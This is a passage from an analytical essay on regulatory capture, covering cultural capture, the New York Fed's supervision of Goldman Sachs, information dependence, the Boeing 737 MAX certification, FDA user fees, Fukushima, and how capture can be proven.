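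Psychologists can create group loyalty by sorting volunteers into groups at random or by some trivial trait. They test for it by asking the volunteers to share out money or play games of trust. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that people gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Swiss officer trainees likewise trusted members of their own platoon more than trainees in other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random.

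The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton add that people get satisfaction from behaving as they think a member of their group should. A regulator therefore has two identities that matter, one based on whether she feels closer to bankers or to their customers, and the other on how she sees her job. Suppose a bank argues that being free to charge late fees lowers the cost of credit for everybody else. A regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will find this easier to believe than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, even if both want the same thing for the public.

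Kwak gives an example from 2010, when a team setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency to protect bank customers, visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the agency that already regulated the institution, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status also affects how people treat strangers. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave volunteers a trivia quiz and called some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but in effect at random. The volunteers then played a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, and players offered more to the stars. People also copy those they admire, even in matters where the admired person has no special skill. In one society that Kwak mentions, people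 listened to great turtle hunters more than to others on public affairs. People do this partly out of deference and partly because they want to gain status by holding the opinions that go with it.

Before 2008 American finance had money, glamour and academic prestige. At the peak, 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work took jobs in finance. Regulators deciding how much capital a bank needed had to choose between an old rule, which treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, and new statistical models. Everyone knew the old rule was wrong. Famous economists supported the new approach, though nobody had tested it in practice. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics could reasonably side with the economists, so it is hard to separate the influence of prestige from good sense.

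People also want to be well thought of by those they have relationships with. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when fast colleagues could see them from behind, but only if their shifts often overlapped. Steve Randy Waldman, a finance blogger, left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury in 2009 more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak went to a similar meeting a few months later and reports that the only material benefit was cookies. Industry has far more chances to build such ties than its critics do. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, guessed that more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

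The experiments show that people favour others for reasons unconnected with money or evidence, but their subjects were mostly volunteers playing for small sums. A player dividing ten dollars with a stranger knows little about the stranger except a label, whereas a regulator has files, colleagues and the prospect of a court reviewing her decision. Kwak answers that such favouritism should matter most when the files do not settle the question, because people who cannot assess an argument rely instead on their opinion of the person making it.

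Kwak therefore expects cultural capture where the issues are technical and it is unclear who gains from each policy, where regulators resemble and mix with the industry's representatives, and where the industry enjoys prestige or serves a purpose that regulators admire. He also expects more of it where the law makes bribery difficult, since companies will use whatever other influence they have. He told ProMarket that technology companies meet two of the conditions, because they are highly technical and widely seen as the future. But they often have powerful opponents. Telecoms companies, for example, fought them over net neutrality, the rule that networks must treat all internet traffic alike. Mortgage lenders in the early 2000s had no such opponent, because both the Clinton and Bush administrations welcomed the spread of home ownership. Kwak usually contrasts the bank regulators with the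 Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who want to protect the environment and where well-organised environmental groups meet industry on more equal terms.

### An honest approval that harms the public

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a product that would bring the public 10 units of benefit. A disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and the true chance of one is 3%. The expected harm is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so approval would leave the public 20 units worse off on average, and she should refuse. But she trained with the company's engineers, thinks highly of them, and accepts the company's estimate of 0.5%. She therefore expects only 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units of harm, sees a net benefit of 5, and approves.

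Penalties for bribery cannot change the regulator's decision, because the company has paid her nothing. A ban on joining it later makes no difference if she never hoped to. A reward for disclosure, as in Tirole's model, would not help either, because she is hiding nothing. She would gladly publish the 0.5% figure and her reasons for believing it, and doubling the reward would not change the figure. A prize for new proof of danger might persuade her to look further, but she would think she had little chance of winning it. Kwak notes that a regulator who sides with an industry for gain would take a better offer from its opponents. Such an offer would not sway this regulator, because she believes the industry is right.

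She may not learn of her mistake from experience either. If she approves ten such products and their risks are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. She will most likely see ten successes and trust the company's engineers more, even though the ten approvals together leave the public worse off by 200 on average.

The regulator approves if she believes the chance of disaster is below 1%, the point at which expected harm equals the benefit of 10. Suppose she takes a weighted average of the company's estimate of 0.5% and an independent estimate of 3%. She will approve only if she gives the company's figure more than 80% of the weight, so mild sympathy would not be enough. If the independent estimate is instead 1.2%, and correct, a weight of about 29% is enough, but each wrong approval then does the public an average net harm of only 2. Weak biases like those in the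 experiments therefore matter mostly in close cases, and they do serious harm only over many decisions. A large mistake in a single case requires almost complete trust in the company, or a regulator who never obtained an independent estimate.

### Changing minds and choosing people

The regulator could have come to believe the company's figure in two ways. The job may have changed her views (socialisation), or she may already have held them when someone appointed or promoted her (selection). Either process can leave an agency in the same state.

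Philip Diehl, who had worked in Congress and the executive branch and as a regulator, described socialisation in a comment on Kwak's blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*. He had watched it happen to others and, looking back, to himself. People arrive sceptical of the conventional wisdom but compromise to get things done. Their behaviour then conflicts with their scepticism, which they unconsciously give up over time. Kwak describes a similar process in his chapter. A regulator who thinks banks harm their customers will feel uneasy about ruling for the banks, but the unease goes away if she comes to believe that free markets help customers. If siding with the banks also helps her career, she can now do so with a clear conscience. A belief can therefore be sincere even if a material motive helped to form it.

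Selection can change an agency's outlook even if nobody who works there changes their mind. For example, an agency might have 100 examiners, of whom half trust the industry's risk models and half doubt them. If ten doubters are passed over for promotion and resign each year, and the agency replaces them with people who trust the models, only ten doubters will be left after four years. Everyone on the staff would still truthfully tell a researcher that the job had not changed their views.

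For the most senior American financial officials, selection seems the better explanation. Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for most of the two decades before the crisis, and Larry Summers and Tim Geithner each served as Treasury secretary. Kwak points out in *Incentives and Ideology* (2014), a reply to a review of books on the crisis, that all three believed lightly regulated financial markets were good for the economy, and that the presidents who appointed them endorsed this belief. He also grants that from Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents could appoint officials who had favoured looser rules long before they reached Washington. An industry that helped to choose the officials may have captured the agency through them, but an elected president who chose people who shared his programme was doing what presidents normally do. Diehl, too, distinguishes cultural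 capture from the arrival of partisans in government posts.

Below that level, both processes operate at once, and socialisation need not favour the industry. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) describes a rush of hiring that was increasing the bank supervision staff of its New York branch by 18.2%. Many recruits had valuable industry experience, but the reviewers warned that they could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective". The reviewers were relying on the job to change the outlook the recruits arrived with.

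Preventing capture requires knowing how it arises in a given agency. Moving examiners to a different bank every few years interrupts their friendships with bank staff, but it achieves little if the agency hires only people who already agree with the banks.

### American financial regulation before 2008

In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, saying the fees broke California law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant only South Dakota, the home of Citibank's card business, could limit the fees. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, and fifteen backed Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

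Kwak opens his chapter with the case because it was typical of the period. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into securities and later declined to enforce consumer protection law against their non-bank subsidiaries. The four main banking agencies lowered the capital that banks had to hold against complex bundles of loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, and hardly used the new oversight powers it gained in exchange.

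Regulators heard many objections at the time and kept deciding for the industry. When the Comptroller's office proposed in 2003 to override more state laws, it received over 2,700 letters, and most of the letters that weren't form letters opposed the plan. The office made some changes but kept the core of the proposal. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and Summers criticised him strongly, and policy did not change.

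The regulators probably believed they were right. According to ProMarket's introduction to its interview with Kwak, there was no evidence that industry groups paid them to make these decisions, or that they knowingly acted against the public. In a 2003 speech that Kwak quotes in *Incentives and Ideology*, Greenspan said that private regulation usually restrained excessive risk-taking far better than the government did. An official secretly doing an industry a favour has no need to announce a general theory that would embarrass him if it failed.

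Many of these decisions proved disastrous in the crisis that began in 2007, but Kwak acknowledges that this does not prove they were unreasonable when officials made them. A sound decision can turn out badly by chance, and economists had offered plausible arguments that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get. Some decisions are much harder to excuse. For example, no theory of efficient markets required the Office of Thrift Supervision to let IndyMac, a mortgage lender, backdate an injection of capital so that it looked healthier than it was.

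Even that example may not show the effect of a shared outlook, because the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and seems to have competed for those institutions by promising lax regulation. Public-choice economists could explain this by the agency's financial incentives alone. Elsewhere, regulators could have learned their faith in markets from academic finance, conservative think tanks or the politicians who appointed them. An official persuaded by economics journals would have signed the same rule as one who identified with bankers, and defended it in the same words.

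Kwak also has to explain the timing. People have always favoured their friends and deferred to the successful, so this alone cannot explain why deregulation sped up when it did. He replies that conditions made these habits more powerful. Finance became harder to understand, bankers' pay rose far above officials' salaries, and new products such as complex derivatives had no precedents to guide a decision. This is plausible, but the same changes also made a future job at a bank more attractive. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably contributed to the deregulation, not that it was the main cause, and he expects that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it was decisive. Critics question whether cultural capture differs at all from what he calls "plain old ideology".

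### The New York Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest banks on Wall Street, but it failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. Beim could question anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret. He and eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. The employees had little reason to hold back, so Beim's report is unusually good evidence of what they thought.

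Beim's 27-page report describes two kinds of deference. Supervisors deferred to the banks and were slow to look for problems or follow up on them firmly. They also deferred to each other. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and layers of vetting softened their findings in search of consensus. Officials had noticed risk building up before the crisis and held long presentations about it, but Beim told ProPublica that none of those meetings ended with a decision to act. The New York Fed had observed the danger but failed at the last of the four steps of oversight.

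One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to take the remark out, and he refused. Three weeks is little time to befriend bankers, so if the remark was accurate, newcomers were more likely absorbing their own colleagues' habits, and rotating examiners between banks, which the New York Fed already did every few years, would not have prevented that. But these opinions were gathered just after a disaster, when everybody was looking for an explanation. They show that employees saw deference, but not what caused it.

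Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with the rules, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She was worried by what she saw and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before her job ended after seven months.

The first dispute in the recordings concerned the Spanish bank Santander. In January 2012 Santander moved shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then give them back. This reduced the capital Santander needed and helped it announce early that it had met a European requirement. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, put Goldman's fee at $40 million. In a clip from ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, he calls the deal "legal but shady" and says he wants to keep the Goldman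 executives nervous.

Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the Fed's "no objection". Goldman's executives said the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried about discouraging Goldman from volunteering such information in future, although the law requires banks to hand over whatever the Fed asks for. The examiner suggested telling the bank not to mistake the team's questions for criticism. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would require nothing of Goldman, but it is unclear whether anyone sent it.

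This sounds like deference, but Silva had given Segarra another reason for holding back. The New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in", he told her, because the lawyer did not want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. If the lawyer was right, even a supervisor with no sympathy for Goldman might have stopped there. Segarra thought there was more to find, since Goldman might not have made the money-laundering checks that Fed guidance called for. When she raised this at a meeting, the group ignored her, which limited legal powers would not explain.

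The second dispute led to her dismissal. After months of work, Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She and another examiner say that specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her in April. In May a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Two compliance experts later told ProPublica that the code would not satisfy the guidance. Silva repeatedly asked Segarra to say that Goldman had at least the pieces of a policy. She refused, but said that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Silva dismissed her a week later.

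The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, and Goldman says she was wrong about its policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. Some colleagues found her abrasive, though another former examiner called her a breath of fresh air. On the recordings, she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses.

In their last argument, Silva said that he had lost the Santander dispute largely by insisting that the deal was fraudulent, after which nobody took him seriously. He feared that her finding would lose this case in the same way. The Fed's lawyers had already decided that Goldman had a policy, and he seems to have wanted a milder finding that would survive review inside his own institution. His explanation had little to do with regard for Goldman, but an examiner who admired bankers might have pressed her in the same way, and a listener could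 not tell from the pressure alone which motive was behind it.

Personal history is also a poor guide to who would go easy on the bank in this case. Silva had worked at the New York Fed since 1992. In another recorded meeting, he told his team he had been disappointed when Goldman's executives at first refused to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008, and said they "weren't thinking as Americans". Segarra had worked for three banks and had interviewed for jobs at Goldman three or four times. Based on background and career prospects, she was more likely than Silva to go easy on the bank, but she refused to change her finding.

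The ProPublica reporter Jake Bernstein gave a simpler explanation to NPR, the American public radio network. Examiners who work inside a bank need information from people they see every day. Being friendly makes it easier to get, but friendliness can gradually become deference. This could happen even to an examiner who never adopted the bankers' outlook, as long as she needed their co-operation to do her job.

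## The view that dependence is enough

An official can distrust an industry, have no friends in it and want no job there, and still be unable to regulate it without its help. Overseers commonly depend on information, skilled staff and money from the companies they check. A legislature can add another kind of dependence by telling one agency both to police an industry and to help it grow, because the agency then fails at one of its two tasks whenever the industry does badly.

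### Information that only the industry has

American agencies make most of their rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments from anyone, and issuing a final version that opponents can challenge in court. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how companies can come to control this process by supplying too much information. A company can send an agency as much material as it likes, and the law obliges the agency to consider all of it. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs, so lawyers have to sort their strong arguments from their weak ones. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described one rule that drew 481 commenters and took 1,600 hours of staff time in one week.

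Any technical point might later support a lawsuit, so the staff address each one, often by adding detail to the rule. As the rule gets longer and more complex, groups with little money struggle to follow it. They also find it hard to explain to donors why it matters that a factory must measure its emissions weekly rather than annually, and many give up. The agency then hears mainly from the industry, which can credibly threaten to sue. Even staff who joined to fight pollution may be relieved when the industry drafts the text, because that is the quickest way to get a binding rule.

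The dependence starts before the public sees a proposal. In research by Cary Coglianese that Wagner quotes, one EPA official said that without the industry's help the agency would be consulting textbooks and writing "rules that are ridiculous". A corporate official told Coglianese that he had spent about nine months preparing a 300-page document, including a draft regulation and technical data, before the agency had really begun work.

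Wagner and two colleagues collected preliminary figures on the EPA's rules for toxic air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the EPA recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry per rule, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Industry then commented on every rule and wrote more than 76% of the comments. Public-interest representatives, a category that included state and local regulators, commented on fewer than half of the rules and wrote about 5% of the comments. Between proposal and final rule, the EPA made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it.

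The count of changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives an exemption for one kind of valve the same weight as a higher limit for a carcinogen. Some of the weakening changes must also have corrected real mistakes, which is the purpose of the comment stage, and an agency that expects pressure from one side may propose a stricter rule than it wants. The figures on early contacts are stronger evidence, because they show whom the EPA was hearing from while it wrote the proposal. Wagner limits her claim to obscure technical rules. When a rule is in the news, both sides have reason to make their arguments short and clear. She also grants that nobody can separate the effect of excess information from an agency's other weaknesses.

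Information capture works even on officials determined to resist it. It can also happen without any company trying to manipulate anyone, for example if lawyers submit every document they have because they fear leaving out something they will need in court. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not call that capture, but the lack of intent does not reduce the air pollution.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments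 alone are not an obvious means of information capture. Their result is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with citations, but it does not refute much of Wagner's account. They excluded reports attached as supplements, which could contain much of the material, and did not study private meetings held before a proposal. A company can also describe how its own product works without citing anyone, so a study of citations can miss that information.

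The political scientist Nolan McCarty reaches a similar conclusion without assuming excessive paperwork. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows much about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about their effects only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants.

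A simplified example, which is not McCarty's own model, shows why. A regulator wants banks to hold capital worth 12% of their assets, after allowing for every loophole, and the banks want 6%. She considers a miss in either direction equally bad. If she writes the rule herself, the result will be either 10% or 14%, and she cannot tell in advance which. The banks offer a scheme that reliably produces a known figure. She will accept any figure down to 10%, because that is no worse for her than her own rule. If finance becomes so complicated that her own rule would miss by five points, she will accept 7%, even though she still wants 12% and thinks the banks are wrong.

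In McCarty's model, solving the problem by appointing a tougher regulator also has a drawback. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears the agency will use what it learns to impose a policy the firm dislikes. A hostile regulator may therefore have less to learn from than a friendly one.

After the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while opponents of intervention thought restructuring would be futile or harmful. McCarty (2013) notes in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* that a middle course seems to have won, leaving the basic structure of finance alone and giving the agencies more capacity and power. If complexity makes regulators dependent, that choice left the cause in place and relied on the agencies to keep up with it. The economist Mark Calabria recommends simplicity because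 special interests have the most influence where regulators need the industry's help to understand an issue.

People who work in finance tend to accept the dependence and deny that it amounts to capture. For CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* (2016), consultants interviewed 73 senior people in North America, Britain and Asia, 22 of them regulators and the rest from financial firms. Most did not think capture was a persistent or harmful problem, and most thought that more contact led to better rules. One asked how regulators could avoid needless burdens on the industry without speaking to someone in it. That is a fair question, but the study defined capture as corruption of the regulatory process, so an honest regulator who accepted 7% because she could not write a better rule would not have counted as captured.

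### Borrowed expertise and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do part of its checking. It used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt with it directly. In 2009 Boeing adopted an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company chose the engineers and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. In 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all such work itself for every manufacturer.

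In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 with larger engines to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees based on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

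The FAA delegated more of the checking as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 it had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA certified the first MAX model on 8 March 2017 as an amended version of an existing aircraft, the twelfth derivative of the 737, as the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff record in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

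The FAA missed the danger partly because Boeing withheld information, so delegation alone does not explain the failure. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee staff's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020 found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. According to the staff's interim findings, which Good Morning America reported, Boeing also played down how new MCAS was, to avoid closer scrutiny and a requirement for more pilot training. Boeing had a commercial reason to do this, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

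In January 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. The FAA group never learned that MCAS now worked at low speed, and it agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Other FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, did know of the change. An international panel of aviation authorities had found in 2019 that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through largely disconnected groups.

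The two failures made each other worse. According to the committee's staff, at least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and none reported it. An FAA engineer who had assessed the system herself might have objected to its reliance on one sensor, which Boeing had not hidden, but the safety analysis she read would have described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. With more engineers of its own, the FAA would have relied less on Boeing's staff but would still have needed Boeing to disclose what it knew.

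Some of the FAA's failures had neither cause. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". On the MAX, those experts had wanted better protection for the rudder cables. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. By then the agency had the information and the expertise, and did not act on them.

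The inquiries disagreed about delegation. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the House staff, who worked for the Democratic majority, listed conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight among five main factors. The other three were production pressure, faulty assumptions and concealment. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, also denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

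Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which employees act on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under that law reported that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation, because managers could affect these employees' pay and job security. A fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight a month earlier, and Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, later told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off. The FAA still renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years in May 2025, so in 2026 Boeing employees are still certifying Boeing's work on the government's behalf. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from signing off individual MAX aircraft for delivery. It gave part of that task back in September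 2025, with Boeing and the FAA signing off aircraft in alternate weeks.

### Drug companies' fees

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new medicines with money from Congress, and patients and companies both complained that reviews were too slow. That year the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by fixed deadlines. Those deadlines are now about six months for urgent drugs and ten for others. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

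A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy approval. The FDA depends on the industry because the fees lapse every five years unless Congress extends them, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its deadlines and other goals with the industry. If the talks failed, the agency could lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. This view overlaps with Stigler's, because an agency's budget is a material interest even when no official gains personally.

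Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether deadlines affect safety in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine. Approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. If, hypothetically, companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, odds 5.5 times as high would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

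FDA staff replied in the same journal that the paper had some of the drugs' details wrong, and that the association was no longer statistically significant once these were corrected. Carpenter's group corrected its data and defended the general pattern. In 2012, he and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Rushed reviews might not be the cause, since difficult drugs might both take longer to review and be riskier. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many safety problems, since their reviews took even longer.

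The public may gain overall from deadlines even if they cause some bad approvals. Congress's Government Accountability Office compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after, and found that safety withdrawals rose only from 3.1% to 3.5% of new drugs. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On those figures, the fees benefited patients as well as companies. But an agency that paid for the same reviewers out of taxes could have been as quick without negotiating its deadlines with the companies it reviews.

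### A duty to promote the industry

From 2001, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector who shut down a reactor might next work for colleagues whose policy required keeping that reactor running.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its backup generators. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for a tsunami less than half that height. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that relations between the regulators and the industry were "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'".

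The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could cut off all its electricity. The regulators did not require the company to prepare for this. They had earlier told operators they need not plan for a long loss of power, and had asked the operators to justify this in writing themselves. They also failed to pass on American advice about how to keep a damaged reactor cool. Acting on any of this would have been difficult for an agency whose ministry had assured the public for years that Japanese reactors were safe, because a new safety requirement implied that the old ones had been inadequate.

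The regulators' double duty was only one source of dependence. The commission also blamed their lack of expertise, which led them to let operators apply some measures voluntarily. TEPCO also withheld information. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company gave the agency that figure only four days before the disaster. Retired officials had long taken jobs with power companies, which also fits the public-choice view.

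In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry, with five commissioners who do not take orders from ministers. The law restricted its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority made owners of old reactors meet new standards. By the end of 2024 only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted, although courts, local governments and the cost of repairs explain part of that. In November 2024 the authority formally refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

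Removing an agency's duty to promote an industry does not remove the other kinds of dependence. Congress took the promotion of aviation out of the FAA's mission in 1996, after an airliner crashed in Florida. Thirteen years later, Boeing began choosing the engineers who acted for the agency.

### How dependence can turn into agreement

Richard Olney, the railway lawyer who advised against abolishing the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1892, expected it to lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Dependence is one reason he might have been right. An agency that borrows a company's methods will train its recruits in them, and after some years its staff may know no other way to judge the product. Officials who accept a bad bargain because they have no alternative may also come to think it a good one, much as the former regulator Philip Diehl described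 losing his scepticism through repeated compromise. Dependence may also affect who is appointed. If companies put less effort into regulating themselves under a critic, as in McCarty's second result, a government that needs that effort has a reason to appoint someone they trust.

Until that happens, dependence and agreement call for different remedies. The bank regulator who settled for 7% would refuse anything below 10% once better data cut the error in her own rule from five points to two. A regulator who sincerely trusted a company's low estimate of risk might read the same data and change nothing. Dependent officials also tend to record their disagreement, as the FAA's specialists did over the rudder cables, while officials who share the industry's outlook have no objections to record.

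Japan's reform comes close to testing whether the old agency failed because of its place in the ministry or because of its staff's outlook. The new authority, outside the ministry, took over many of the same staff but was much stricter, which suggests that their outlook was not the whole problem. But the disaster had also changed what those officials believed and what the public would tolerate, so we can't tell from the reform how much of the failure came from the agency's place in the ministry.

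## The view that agreement alone is not capture

An official who keeps agreeing with an industry may be right, may be carrying out a programme that voters chose, or may be acting on opinions she formed before she met anyone from the industry. Sceptics argue that none of this is capture, however much the industry gains. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture reflects this view by requiring intent and action by the industry.

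Carpenter and Moss accept that a culturally captured agency may not know it is captured, so its regulators can still be sincere. They agree with Kwak that capture needs no bribe, but they do not infer capture from a regulator's outlook alone. In their view, a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit. If American bank regulators learned their faith in markets from academic journals, and the banks only benefited from the results, then by this test the regulators made an honest mistake and were not captured.

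### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They imagine neighbours who hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father is murdered. The police should take an interest in the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone. In their view, a commissioner's new job with a company she used to regulate is likewise grounds for suspicion but not enough to prove capture.

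They ask an accuser to state a public-interest baseline that others could refute, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests. The accuser must also show that the industry sought this shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Suppose an agency changes the interval between lift inspections from six months to twelve. If independent engineers show that eight months would be safe enough, only the increase from eight to twelve needs explaining. A memo in which the lift companies plan to get the interval lengthened, followed by a rule that uses their wording, would be good evidence that they caused the change. But if the agency also lost half its inspectors that year, it might have gone to twelve months anyway.

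The hardest part is choosing the baseline against which to judge capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using laws that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, so that capture means a departure from the law's purpose. A dispute over tobacco shows why the choice matters. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under the law that covers drugs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, presents this as an agency overcoming capture. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, replies that every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the attempt. The law would seemingly have forced the agency to ban tobacco, since nobody could show that it was safe. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no power to regulate tobacco under that law. An agency that left tobacco alone was therefore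 doing its job under the law as the Court read it, even though it was failing badly if judged by deaths from smoking.

A law can also serve the industry from the start, as Stigler believed state limits on truck weights did. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, another review, notes that Carpenter distinguishes "statutory" capture from "agency" capture. An agency that faithfully applies a law that serves the industry would pass a test based on the law's intent and still shortchange the public.

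Carpenter and Moss doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shielded airlines from competition for decades, meets their standard for capture. They think it comes closest of any American case, but they find the proof of the airlines' causal role incomplete. Wallach reads this as an admission that probably no case meets the definition without controversy. If the Board does not meet the standard, then finding that another agency doesn't meet it either is only weak evidence that the agency was independent.

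### Weak and strong capture

Even a proven case of capture may have done little damage. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter, express the difference between weak and strong capture in a formula. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the loss from capture. The regulation is still worth having as long as

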